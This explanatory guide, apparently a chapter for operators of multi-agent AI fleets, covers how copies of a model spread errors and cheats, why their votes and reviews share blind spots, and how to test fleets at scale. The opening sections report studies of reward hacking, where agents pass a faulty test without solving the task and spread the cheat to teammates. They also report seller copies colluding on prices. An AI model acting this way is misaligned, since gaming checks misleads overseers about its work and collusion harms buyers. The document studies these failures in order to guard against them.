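Copies that share code or notes can pick up methods as well as opinions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied one such method, reward hacking, which means passing an automated check without properly doing the task. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, mostly GPT-5.6 Luna.

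Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct solution always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The table combines results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

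| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, with no statement about acceptance | 6% |
| Accepted cheat | 96% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| Cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Cheat without a label | 64% |
| Cheat without a label, plus a chat warning from an honest agent | 21% |
| Accepted cheat, plus the same kind of warning | 82% |

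Rejecting a cheat helps less than one might expect because other agents can still see the working code, in a setting where every honest solution fails. Rejection removes only the suggestion, made by an "accepted" label, that the system allows the method. Agents often cited acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label, since written reasoning can omit the actual causes of a model's behavior.

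Some of the cheating after rejection may not have been copied. Telling lone agents in a single sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted raised cheating among them to 44%, even though they had no example to copy. Much cheating (34%) remained after review, but it is unclear how much of it the example caused.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If agents were more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, neighbours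 would also cheat together without copying, which may explain part of the gap. But in a separate test, almost no agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record, so team size alone doesn't explain the cheating.

The habit of cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, where no cheat had been accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

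Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested other versions and other cheats in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, and the models ranked differently. They trained small models in a way that led to cheating, then gave the small models' code as examples to models without that training. After seeing ten examples of the more contagious cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. An operator therefore has to test the version it runs rather than rely on the developer's name.

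Their results also suggest why hard tasks are more dangerous. Suppose each copy sees *k* solutions that passed the check in the previous round, a copy that sees one cheat adopts it with probability *θ*, and a copy that sees none solves the task honestly with probability *u*. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing solutions changes each round by a factor of about

*R* = *kθ*/*u*

With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 5%, *R* is 0.28 if honest copies succeed 90% of the time, so cheating dies out. If they succeed only 20% of the time, *R* is 1.25 and cheating spreads. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, honest solutions diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks the cheats persisted in several chains of copies after the source had left. In one chain, the cheats became more common and their justifications in the code became more persuasive.

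### Groups that overlook what one member knows

Contact between copies can also keep good information from affecting a decision. Anthropic gave groups of four copies of a model a choice between two options, for example in hiring. The facts that all four copies had favoured the wrong option, but individual copies held further facts that made the other option the better choice. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single copy with all the facts was nearly always right.

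The models could use the evidence, but the groups failed to pool it. In human groups, discussion often centres on what everyone already knows, and members don't press a fact only they know once a consensus has formed. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models shows that a better model can greatly reduce this problem.

The number of agents holding a view, or a description of one agent as experienced, can distort the result in the same way. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of each. In the first, seven agents found a popular but false news story and three found the expert correction. A summarising agent, told only to weigh the evidence and decide, ended six of ten runs by calling the story true. In the second, five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second agent recommended the correct treatment, but the third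 recommended a wrong one. When the prompts for the last two agents described the third as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can err. Without that description, the final plan was right in all ten runs.

Each test used one scenario, so the exact rates won't carry over to other work. The second result is still a good reason not to call one copy in a fleet "senior" or "expert". All the copies run the same model, so the title adds no information, but the others may defer to the copy that has it.

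### Sellers that match one another's prices

Copies that share a market can influence one another through their prices. In Anthropic's pricing game, between three and eight copies sold a product at the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards cost. When they had a private channel, the copies explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without direct messages, they still matched prices to the penny using the public list.

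Huang and colleagues found collusion less often. Their three sellers could send one another public messages, and the researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more, when the sellers' cost was 10. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the prompt also described the sellers as patient. With so few runs, the differences between prompts may be due to chance, but prices rose without anyone telling the sellers to cooperate.

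Cutting messages between copies may not stop them from acting together, because they can also coordinate through a price list or any other result they can see. An operator whose copies sell for different clients therefore needs a pricing rule or an outside check on prices.

Communication doesn't always help copies cooperate. Anthropic had copies play a repeated game in which each could gain by breaking an agreement, but all lost if everyone broke it. The copies could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and broke the agreement in the same round.

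### What to share and when

The easiest way to protect against a cascade is to have some of the copies answer before they see any other answers. In the log example, the majority of 11 separate answers is wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong less than 2% of the time. The harness can collect these answers and then show the tally to the other copies. The early copies repeat some work and can't build on one another's ideas, so this method suits judgments better than long construction tasks.

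Copies should also pass on evidence, not only conclusions. In the cascade, a published log can break a false consensus, whereas another copied answer adds nothing. In Anthropic's group task, giving one copy all the facts solved almost the whole problem. Sharing evidence does give each copy more text to read, which may be more than it can use well. Evidence also needs filtering, because copies in Vaid's experiments learned the cheat from the shared code. A harness can share a rejected solution's test results and explain why it was rejected without showing the code.

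Limiting contact between copies slows the spread of both errors and good ideas. By the formula for *R*, showing each copy two past solutions instead of five cuts the growth of a rare cheat by 60%, if nothing else changes. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted self-spreading ideas in teams of six coding agents. The ideas spread far less when the first agent could reach only one other, but the researchers had tuned them for fully connected teams, which probably exaggerates the benefit of limiting contact. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26% of agents when neighbours formed tight clusters and 34% when links were random, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

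The evidence for warnings is stronger, but their effect depends on when and where they appear. In Vaid's teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning. One warning in the chat reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. A note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect, and a chat warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in the instructions made agents nearly immune to planted ideas. Adding such a warning takes little effort, but whoever writes it has to know what to warn about.

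The system also needs to avoid approving cheats. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the copies can't see, which someone has to write. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of cheats delivered, though reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

Clearing shared memory between tasks removes old errors along with useful lessons. The small difference between 39% and 32% after a handover suggests that starting a fresh copy with short notes is much safer than continuing a long conversation. Nobody has shown that deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops its spread, and Vaid leaves that to future research. If a fleet has already settled on a bad option, the harness also has to clear the copies' answers and ask each one again separately. Otherwise the existing majority can pull the new answers back to the bad option, as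 it did after the stubborn agents had left.

A few copies can stay isolated throughout as a check on the rest. In the log example, a panel of 11 isolated copies would contradict a wrong cascade about 92% of the time and raise a false alarm about 8% of the time when the fleet was right. The panel needs logs the fleet has not already used. Isolation protects the panel from the other copies' answers, but not from a misleading page that all the copies have read or a blind spot in their shared model.

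Isolating all the copies would stop them from sharing findings and tools, which helped Anthropic's copies search for security flaws. It would also remove a way to agree on rules for scarce resources. In another Anthropic experiment, copies that could not coordinate had to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. They flooded it by checking for openings 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. A shared forum can carry rules, warnings and raw findings from the start, while the harness holds back answers and unverified solutions until enough copies have worked separately.

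## Judging how much agreement between copies is worth

When eleven copies of an agent read separate logs and vote, the majority can correct an error caused by one misleading log, but not a mistake that all eleven make. How much their agreement is worth depends largely on the error correlation, meaning how strongly the copies tend to err together, which an operator can measure before launch.

### Why separate copies fail on the same questions

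A model is more reliable on some questions than on others, as in the earlier example of one supplier's new invoice layout. Let *a* be the chance that a copy answers a given question correctly, and let *p* be the average of *a* over all questions.

On any single question, separate copies differ only through random sampling, so their answers are independent and two copies are both right with probability *a*². Over all questions, the chance that both are right is the average of *a*², which equals *p*² plus the variance of *a*. If errors were independent across the whole set, it would be only *p*². The error correlation *ρ* is this excess as a share of the largest value it could have:

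*ρ* = Var(*a*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

If the model is equally likely to fail on every question, *ρ* is 0. If it is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others, *ρ* is 1 and a second copy adds nothing.

Correlation makes votes less steady, just as it did arrivals at the bar. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the equivalent variance for the share of *N* copies that are right:

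*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

The effective number of copies, *N*ₑ, is the number of independent copies whose share would vary by the same amount. Setting the expression equal to *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*ₑ gives

*N*ₑ = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

However many copies vote, they are worth at most 1/*ρ* independent voters, where *ρ* is the correlation between them. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones.

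Suppose copies answer yes-or-no questions and are right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of eleven would be right 98.8% of the time. Now suppose instead that every copy fails on the same 15% of questions, and that on the rest each copy is right about 94% of the time, independently of the others. Average accuracy is still 80%, but the variance of *a* is 0.113, so *ρ* is 0.113/0.16, or about 0.71, and eleven copies count as only about 1.4 independent ones.

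| Copies voting | Vote accuracy, independent errors | Vote accuracy, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 85.0% |

Voting removes the random slips and leaves the blind spot untouched. Three copies already get most of the possible gain.

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when some hoped that separate teams writing the same program would produce unrelated bugs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) assigned each input a probability of making a randomly chosen program fail. Their calculation, the same as the one above, shows that unless every input is equally hard, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

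Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to one specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. Most of the programs rarely failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence predicted. Copies of a language model are less independent to begin with, because they share the same weights as well as the same problem.

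### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number measures how much the vote varies, not how often it is right. For example, copies in a second fleet might always be right on about 74% of questions and be right 24% of the time on the rest. Each copy's accuracy is then 80% and *ρ* is 0.71, so eleven copies again count as 1.4. But the fleet's vote is right only about 75% of the time, which is worse than a single copy, because on the harder questions a majority is rarely right. *Odds Law* proves that as a fleet grows, the error rate of its majority approaches the share of questions on which a copy is right less than half the time.

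Correlation can fall while a fleet gets worse. If the accuracy of the copies in the first example drops from 94% to 80% outside the blind spot, the extra random errors make the shared errors a smaller fraction of the total. *ρ* falls to about 0.38, and eleven copies count as 2.3 independent ones. But a single copy is right only 68% of the time, and the vote is right 84% of the time. An operator should therefore use *ρ* to decide whether more copies could help, and compare fleets by the accuracy of their votes.

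A unanimous answer can be weaker evidence than a nearly unanimous one. In the first fleet, all eleven copies are wrong together on 15% of questions and right together on about 44%, so a unanimous answer is wrong about a quarter of the time. A ten-to-one answer is almost always right, because the copies disagree only outside the blind spot. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes a nine-member committee in which eight approvals are also better evidence than nine.

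Real data are less extreme. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall. If the judges had been independent and equally good, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. When at least 80% of the samples agreed on an answer to a graduate-level science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises treating unanimity on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning.

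### Measurements on copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' *ρ* was 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent ones. A single copy picked the right answer 70% of the time, and markets of 5 to 40 copies did no better, at 66% to 70%. Imitation explains little of the correlation, although the traders could copy one another by watching the market price. In separate runs, *ρ* was still between 0.59 and 0.65 for the same model, and it averaged 0.68 across four small models.

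The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the preferred one. In two sizes of the Tulu 3 model, this step raised *ρ* from 0.56 to 0.80 and from 0.47 to 0.75. In the formula's terms, it pushed the chance of a right answer on each question towards 0 or 1. The higher correlation can be worth accepting, because the same step raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, a bigger gain than voting gives in the blind-spot example.

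Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut *ρ* from 0.85 to 0.54 and lowered accuracy by about two points. At 1.5, *ρ* fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%, much as in the example of the careless fleet. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered *ρ* from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Between different models, *ρ* was 0.40, the lowest of any remedy that kept accuracy up.

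Roles may not help elsewhere. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave voters different strategies for competition mathematics, such as working backwards, and the votes did not improve.

The study by Begin and colleagues has two main limitations. Its models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters in most tests and 70 billion in one. Its questions came from TruthfulQA, which was written to trigger common misconceptions and so probably inflates *ρ*.

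For current models, the best evidence comes from programming. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one, and ran eight separate attempts at every chain. Claude Opus 5.5 completed an average of 67% of chains per attempt. All eight of its attempts failed on 16% of chains, compared with about one chain in 6,600 if the attempts had been independent.

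Those two figures put *ρ* between about 0.4 and 0.85, so eight attempts count as about 1.1 to 2.2 independent ones. GPT-6 Astra completed 53% of chains per attempt and failed all eight attempts on 36%, which puts its *ρ* between about 0.64 and 0.93. These ranges are wide because the two published rates don't determine the correlation exactly, but both ranges rule out independent attempts.

Repeated samples from one model vary even less when the answers are short. Li and Hai asked 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions and programs without reasoning first. Samples from the same model made nearly the same errors, and a vote among three of them gained almost nothing. In a smaller test of five models that did reason, samples from the same model differed somewhat more.

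*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and for the group with the most errors, five runs were no better than one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when one model estimated the same quantity twice, the errors correlated at 0.91, so thirty estimates were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

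### Errors that different models share

The rate at which two different models both fail a question equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their accuracies across questions. A second model is therefore most useful when it tends to fail on different questions from the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On a leaderboard that tested 71 models on four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had different companies and architectures.

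Unlike *ρ*, this measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It shows whether the models chose the same wrong answer or different ones. On questions with many options, errors spread across different answers do little harm to a vote.

Newer models from competing companies are still closely correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation (*ρ*) was 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised this to 3.8, but the accuracy of the panel's vote fell from 93.3% to 91.5% because the small models were much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored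 90.5% alone.

It is unclear why models from different companies make similar errors. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models to judge preferences, the correlation across their bank of judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so preference training alone probably doesn't explain the similarity. This is compatible with the results of Begin and colleagues, who measured copies of one model in their training experiments.

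People also share errors, though apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

Shared errors can also do harm when the copies work for different organisations. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that could all adopt one algorithm to assess people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises the result: the shared algorithm may look best to each firm yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. If five employers each used a copy from the blind-spot example, a qualified applicant would face a 15% chance of rejection by all five, compared with 0.03% for five independent evaluators of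 the same accuracy.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the applicants that model ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. But random choice is a weak baseline, since accurate employers judging independently would also all turn away the weakest applicants.

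### When hard questions explain the correlation

Some researchers doubt that such figures show models to be unusually alike, because any set of competent agents will tend to fail together on hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards and allowed each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain any pattern of agreement, so a claim that models agree "too much" always depends on the baseline.

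Their second experiment limits what the first can prove. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors looked almost independent. As they added other companies' models, the shared errors reappeared. The method estimates difficulty from the models' failures, so it can't distinguish a hard question from a blind spot that every model in the sample shares.

The objection is true by construction for copies of one model, because the derivation of *ρ* gave each question its own success rate, and the copies are independent once that rate is known. This doesn't change the value of a vote. In the running example, the vote fails on 15% of questions whether those questions are hard for everyone or only for this model.

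The distinction does matter when an operator chooses a remedy. If the questions are hard only for this model, another model may answer them. If they are hard for every model and for people, another model will probably fail too, and money is better spent on new evidence or a test. The distinction also matters when someone wants to apply a *ρ* measured on one kind of work to another, because the same model will have a high *ρ* on a mixture of trivial and impossible questions and a low *ρ* on uniformly tricky ones.

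An outside measure of difficulty can help show whether models share errors because the questions are hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people who labelled each item disagreed. Even when split into ten levels, difficulty explained only 13% to 34% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with small models. Adjusting for it left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on one dataset and slightly lower on another. Neither measure captures everything that makes a question hard, but the results suggest that many shared errors are particular to language models.

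### Measuring the correlation and choosing a remedy

An operator needs cases with known answers and a harness that can run copies separately.

1. Draw a few hundred cases from the work the fleet will really do, and check the answer key. A wrong key makes every copy look wrong at once, which inflates *ρ*.
2. Run several copies on each case, with no shared memory or messages.
3. Calculate *p*, the share of all answers that are right, and *c*, the share of pairs of copies on the same case that are both right. Then *ρ* = (*c* − *p*²) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].
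4. List the cases on which fewer than half the copies are right, and try the possible remedies on those.

In the running example, *c* is 75.3%, so *ρ* = (0.753 − 0.64)/0.16 ≈ 0.71. With only a few copies per case, the observed success rates vary partly by luck, so calculating *ρ* from their variance would overstate it. Working from pairs avoids this bias. With 200 cases, the estimate in this example would usually fall between about 0.6 and 0.8.

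The formula also shows when to stop adding copies. It takes 9(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* copies to reach 90% of the limit 1/*ρ*. That is four copies when *ρ* is 0.71 and 36 when *ρ* is 0.2.

| Result on the labelled cases | Remedy to try |
|---|---|
| Most errors are random slips, and few cases defeat more than half the copies | More copies |
| Copies fail together, but another model gets those cases right | Add that model, or switch to it |
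| Several models fail, but succeed when given a missing document or measurement | Different evidence |
| Models fail, but running or checking the result exposes the error | An outside test |
| None of these works | Send such cases to a person |

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar division for trained models in general. When an error comes from randomness in the training procedure, rerunning it on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right. Reruns don't help much if the data lacked the relevant cases, and in the worst case only more data helps. For a fleet, the equivalent of more data is a copy that reads the supplier's own description of its new invoice layout.

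An outside test can also recover correct answers that a vote would discard. In the Colombian law study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. In programming, running tests can sometimes identify the correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains in a typical attempt but 84% in at least one of eight attempts, so a reliable test that picked out the successful attempts would raise the completion rate by 17 points.

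The operator also has to choose how many approvals a decision needs. Li and Hai set the threshold according to the relative cost of approving bad work and rejecting good work, instead of always using a simple majority. This cut the expected loss by about 13%, and allowing for correlated errors brought the reduction to 16%. For committees made up of copies of one model, the total reduction was only 2%.

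An operator comparing two fleets or two versions of a prompt should count cases, because a thousand votes on 100 cases are not a thousand separate observations. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counts votes with one that counts cases. In up to 28% of the samples they drew, the difference was significant only on the test that counts votes.

### When a copy may approve another copy's work

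Review by a second copy is similar to a vote of two. Suppose an author and a reviewer each answer the same yes-or-no question with 80% accuracy, and the harness approves the author's answer if the reviewer's matches. Without a review, 20% of the answers are wrong.

| Reviewer | *ρ* with the author | Work approved | Errors in approved work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 0.71 | 91% | 17% |
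| Different model | 0.40 | 81% | 13% |
| Fully independent | 0 | 68% | 6% |

The reviewer from the same model catches most of the author's random slips but none of the errors in their shared blind spot. The independent reviewer makes the approved work far more reliable, but it also sends back almost a third of all work.

A reviewer usually reads finished work instead of redoing it, and models are poor at judging it. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished code, half of which was correct. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Overall, the verdicts were right 53% of the time. Using a different model as the reviewer did not solve the problem.

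Smaller studies give mixed results. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and gained no significant accuracy. A reviewer from another model family found fewer errors, but its rejections led to a significant gain. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that self-review helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, and suggests that Claude had already caught most of what a second reading could find. The value of a second review therefore depends partly on how much a model checks its own work first, which can change with each version.

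A simple outside signal helps more. The agents in the study by Cuadron and Gupta had usually passed their own tests before submitting faulty code. When the researchers told them only that verification had failed and allowed one repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Telling the agents once which tests had failed worked about as well as three rounds of rejection without details. The signal did not have to be perfect, since wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion share by at most two points. Repairs sometimes broke other parts of the program, so a harness should rerun earlier tests after each one.

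A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author should approve work alone only if errors are easy to undo, or if the operator has tested the reviewer on incorrect work and can accept the share it approves. In other cases, the reviewer can still raise objections, but approval should also depend on something that doesn't share the two copies' blind spot. That could be a test the author couldn't see, a comparison with the original record, a different model that has passed the same trial, or a person.

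The trial should test the reviewer on real mistakes the fleet has made. Planted errors, such as a changed digit, may be easy to spot because they lie outside the copies' shared blind spot. The trial also has to be large enough, because a reviewer that catches all of 30 mistakes could still miss as many as one in ten over the long run.

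## Testing a fleet as it grows and watching it in service

An operator can test a reviewer on one mistake at a time, but has to test a fleet at the size it will have in service, because some failures that are too rare to notice among five copies become routine among a hundred.

A small test can miss a failure that becomes common in a larger fleet, such as deadlock between pairs of copies. *N* copies form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 copies form 10 pairs and 100 copies form 4,950. Suppose each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deadlocking on any given day, independently of the others. Among five copies, a deadlock then occurs about once every 1,000 days, and a month-long test has a 97% chance of finding no deadlock. With 100 copies, the chance of at least one deadlock is 39% each day.

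Other failures start abruptly. If a shared service can handle 60 copies, a test with 50 may run as well as a test with 5. A small test can also overstate the risk, as in DPBench, where the deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% when the table grew from five philosophers to ten. It can even suggest the opposite of what a fleet will do, as with the Llama populations that settled on the word a single copy disfavoured.

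The benefit of adding copies also changes as a fleet grows. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of the information needed for a task. The agents exchanged the right information but often failed to combine it into a correct answer. The effort of coordinating increased with group size and eventually cancelled the gain from working in parallel.

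### A test procedure

1. List everything the copies share, including the model version, instructions, tools, login credentials, rate limits, databases, web pages, start times and the people who answer their questions. Note the capacity of each item and what a copy does when it is unavailable.
2. Run the fleet at increasing sizes, for example 1, 5, 20, 50, 100 and 150 copies if the plan is for 100. Keep the workload per copy constant and leave shared services at their real capacity. If five copies get 50 tasks an hour, 100 copies should get 1,000. If they got only 50, most would sit idle and contention would stay hidden.
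3. Remove each shared item in turn, in two ways. First give every copy a private version, such as its own database. If a failure disappears, the shared database was part of the cause. Then make the shared item unavailable and see whether the copies stop safely or look for a way around it.
4. Apply one shock to all the copies at the same moment, such as expiring every login or changing the layout of a page they all read. Then end the shock and time the recovery. If throughput stays low, the fleet may be in a metastable failure such as a retry storm.
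5. Kill copies while they hold locks or are halfway through a change. Freeze others until their leases have expired, then let them continue and check that the storage system rejects their late writes.
6. Repeat each condition often enough to detect the failure rate that matters.

Tests that shock the system or kill copies should be run with the full fleet, since five copies that all ask for help at once may not even form a queue. If running hundreds of live copies costs too much, the operator can simulate most of them from recorded responses, as Flint and colleagues did, and check the results against smaller live runs.

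Engineers have long tested ordinary distributed software by causing faults on purpose, but the practice is newer for language-model agents. Meiklejohn describes MAS-FIRE, a framework that injects 15 kinds of fault, including floods of messages and messages that circulate endlessly. In one test, an agent had instructions to obey another agent unconditionally. Systems running on GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while those running on DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model on most benchmarks, scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones. Fault tests are therefore worth repeating after a model upgrade, even if the new model is more capable.

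Reid and colleagues advise treating a fleet as a different system if its prompt is reworded or it is given an extra tool. They also suggest deliberately rewording the prompts, without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour changes.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a fleet fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test can't rule out with 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

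*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a fleet that completes thirty test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 10%. If each run represents a day's work, the fleet could fail about once every ten days.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failure in 30 runs raises the limit to about 15%. A run is a trial of the whole fleet, so one run with 100 copies gives only one observation of whether a fleet-wide deadlock occurs. Thirty runs on the same tasks also provide little evidence about how the fleet will handle new tasks.

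Few operators can carry out 3,000 full-size runs. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures with hostile tests and deliberate interference instead of more runs under normal conditions. A test that freezes a copy at the most dangerous moment may need only ten runs to expose a fault that would otherwise take years to appear. However, such a test doesn't measure how often the fault will occur in service.

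Reid and colleagues estimate the failure rate in service by multiplying the rate in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation matches reality poorly. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 3, the operator should plan for 6%. When a test finds no failures, this method gives an estimate of zero, so it is safer to multiply the upper limit from the rule of three, which is 3 divided by the number of runs. For 30 runs without a failure, that limit is 10%, and a factor of 3 gives a planning figure of 30%.

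### Four stages of exposure

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, divides testing into four stages. Testing starts with simplified simulations, then moves to a sandbox, where the agents face realistic conditions but can't affect the outside world. The third stage is a limited pilot in the real world, with extra safeguards and closer human supervision, and the last is full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't fit those of the previous stage, the operator should find out why before going on.

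The report warns that closer supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. A pilot's small size is a second weakness when the agents are identical copies. The sandbox can test 100 copies under artificial conditions, and the pilot can test five under real ones, but the full fleet first runs under real conditions when it goes into service. An operator can narrow this gap by growing the pilot in steps, repeating the same checks at each size and reducing human help to its planned level before the last step.

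### Finding the cause in the logs

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several agents, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. When several language models judged why runs had failed, they disagreed on the details. The logs therefore need to record whether each result was correct, which copy produced it, the task, the versions of the model and prompt, and every document or resource the copy used.

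A useful first step in diagnosing a failure is to align the timestamps in all the copies' logs. If many copies that had no contact with each other start failing within the same minute, the failures probably share a cause, such as an update or a changed web page. If errors appear first in one copy and then in those that read its work, the copies are probably passing them on. If each copy acts correctly but waits for another, the problem is in how they interact.

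Next, the operator compares the failed copies with the healthy ones. Suppose 40 of 100 copies fail, and 38 of those 40 had read a new price list, compared with 5 of the 60 healthy copies. The price list is the most likely cause. To check, the operator can replay some of the failed tasks with the old list and everything else unchanged.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several tools that automate parts of this search by trying to identify the responsible agent and step. One of them, AgenTracer, is a small model trained on logs of runs that researchers had injected with faults or replayed with one step changed. The paper notes that such methods rely mainly on the record of a run and don't explicitly use the map of which agents communicate. A fleet's logs should include that map, because without it nobody can tell whether agents copied an error from one another or made it separately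 because of a common cause.

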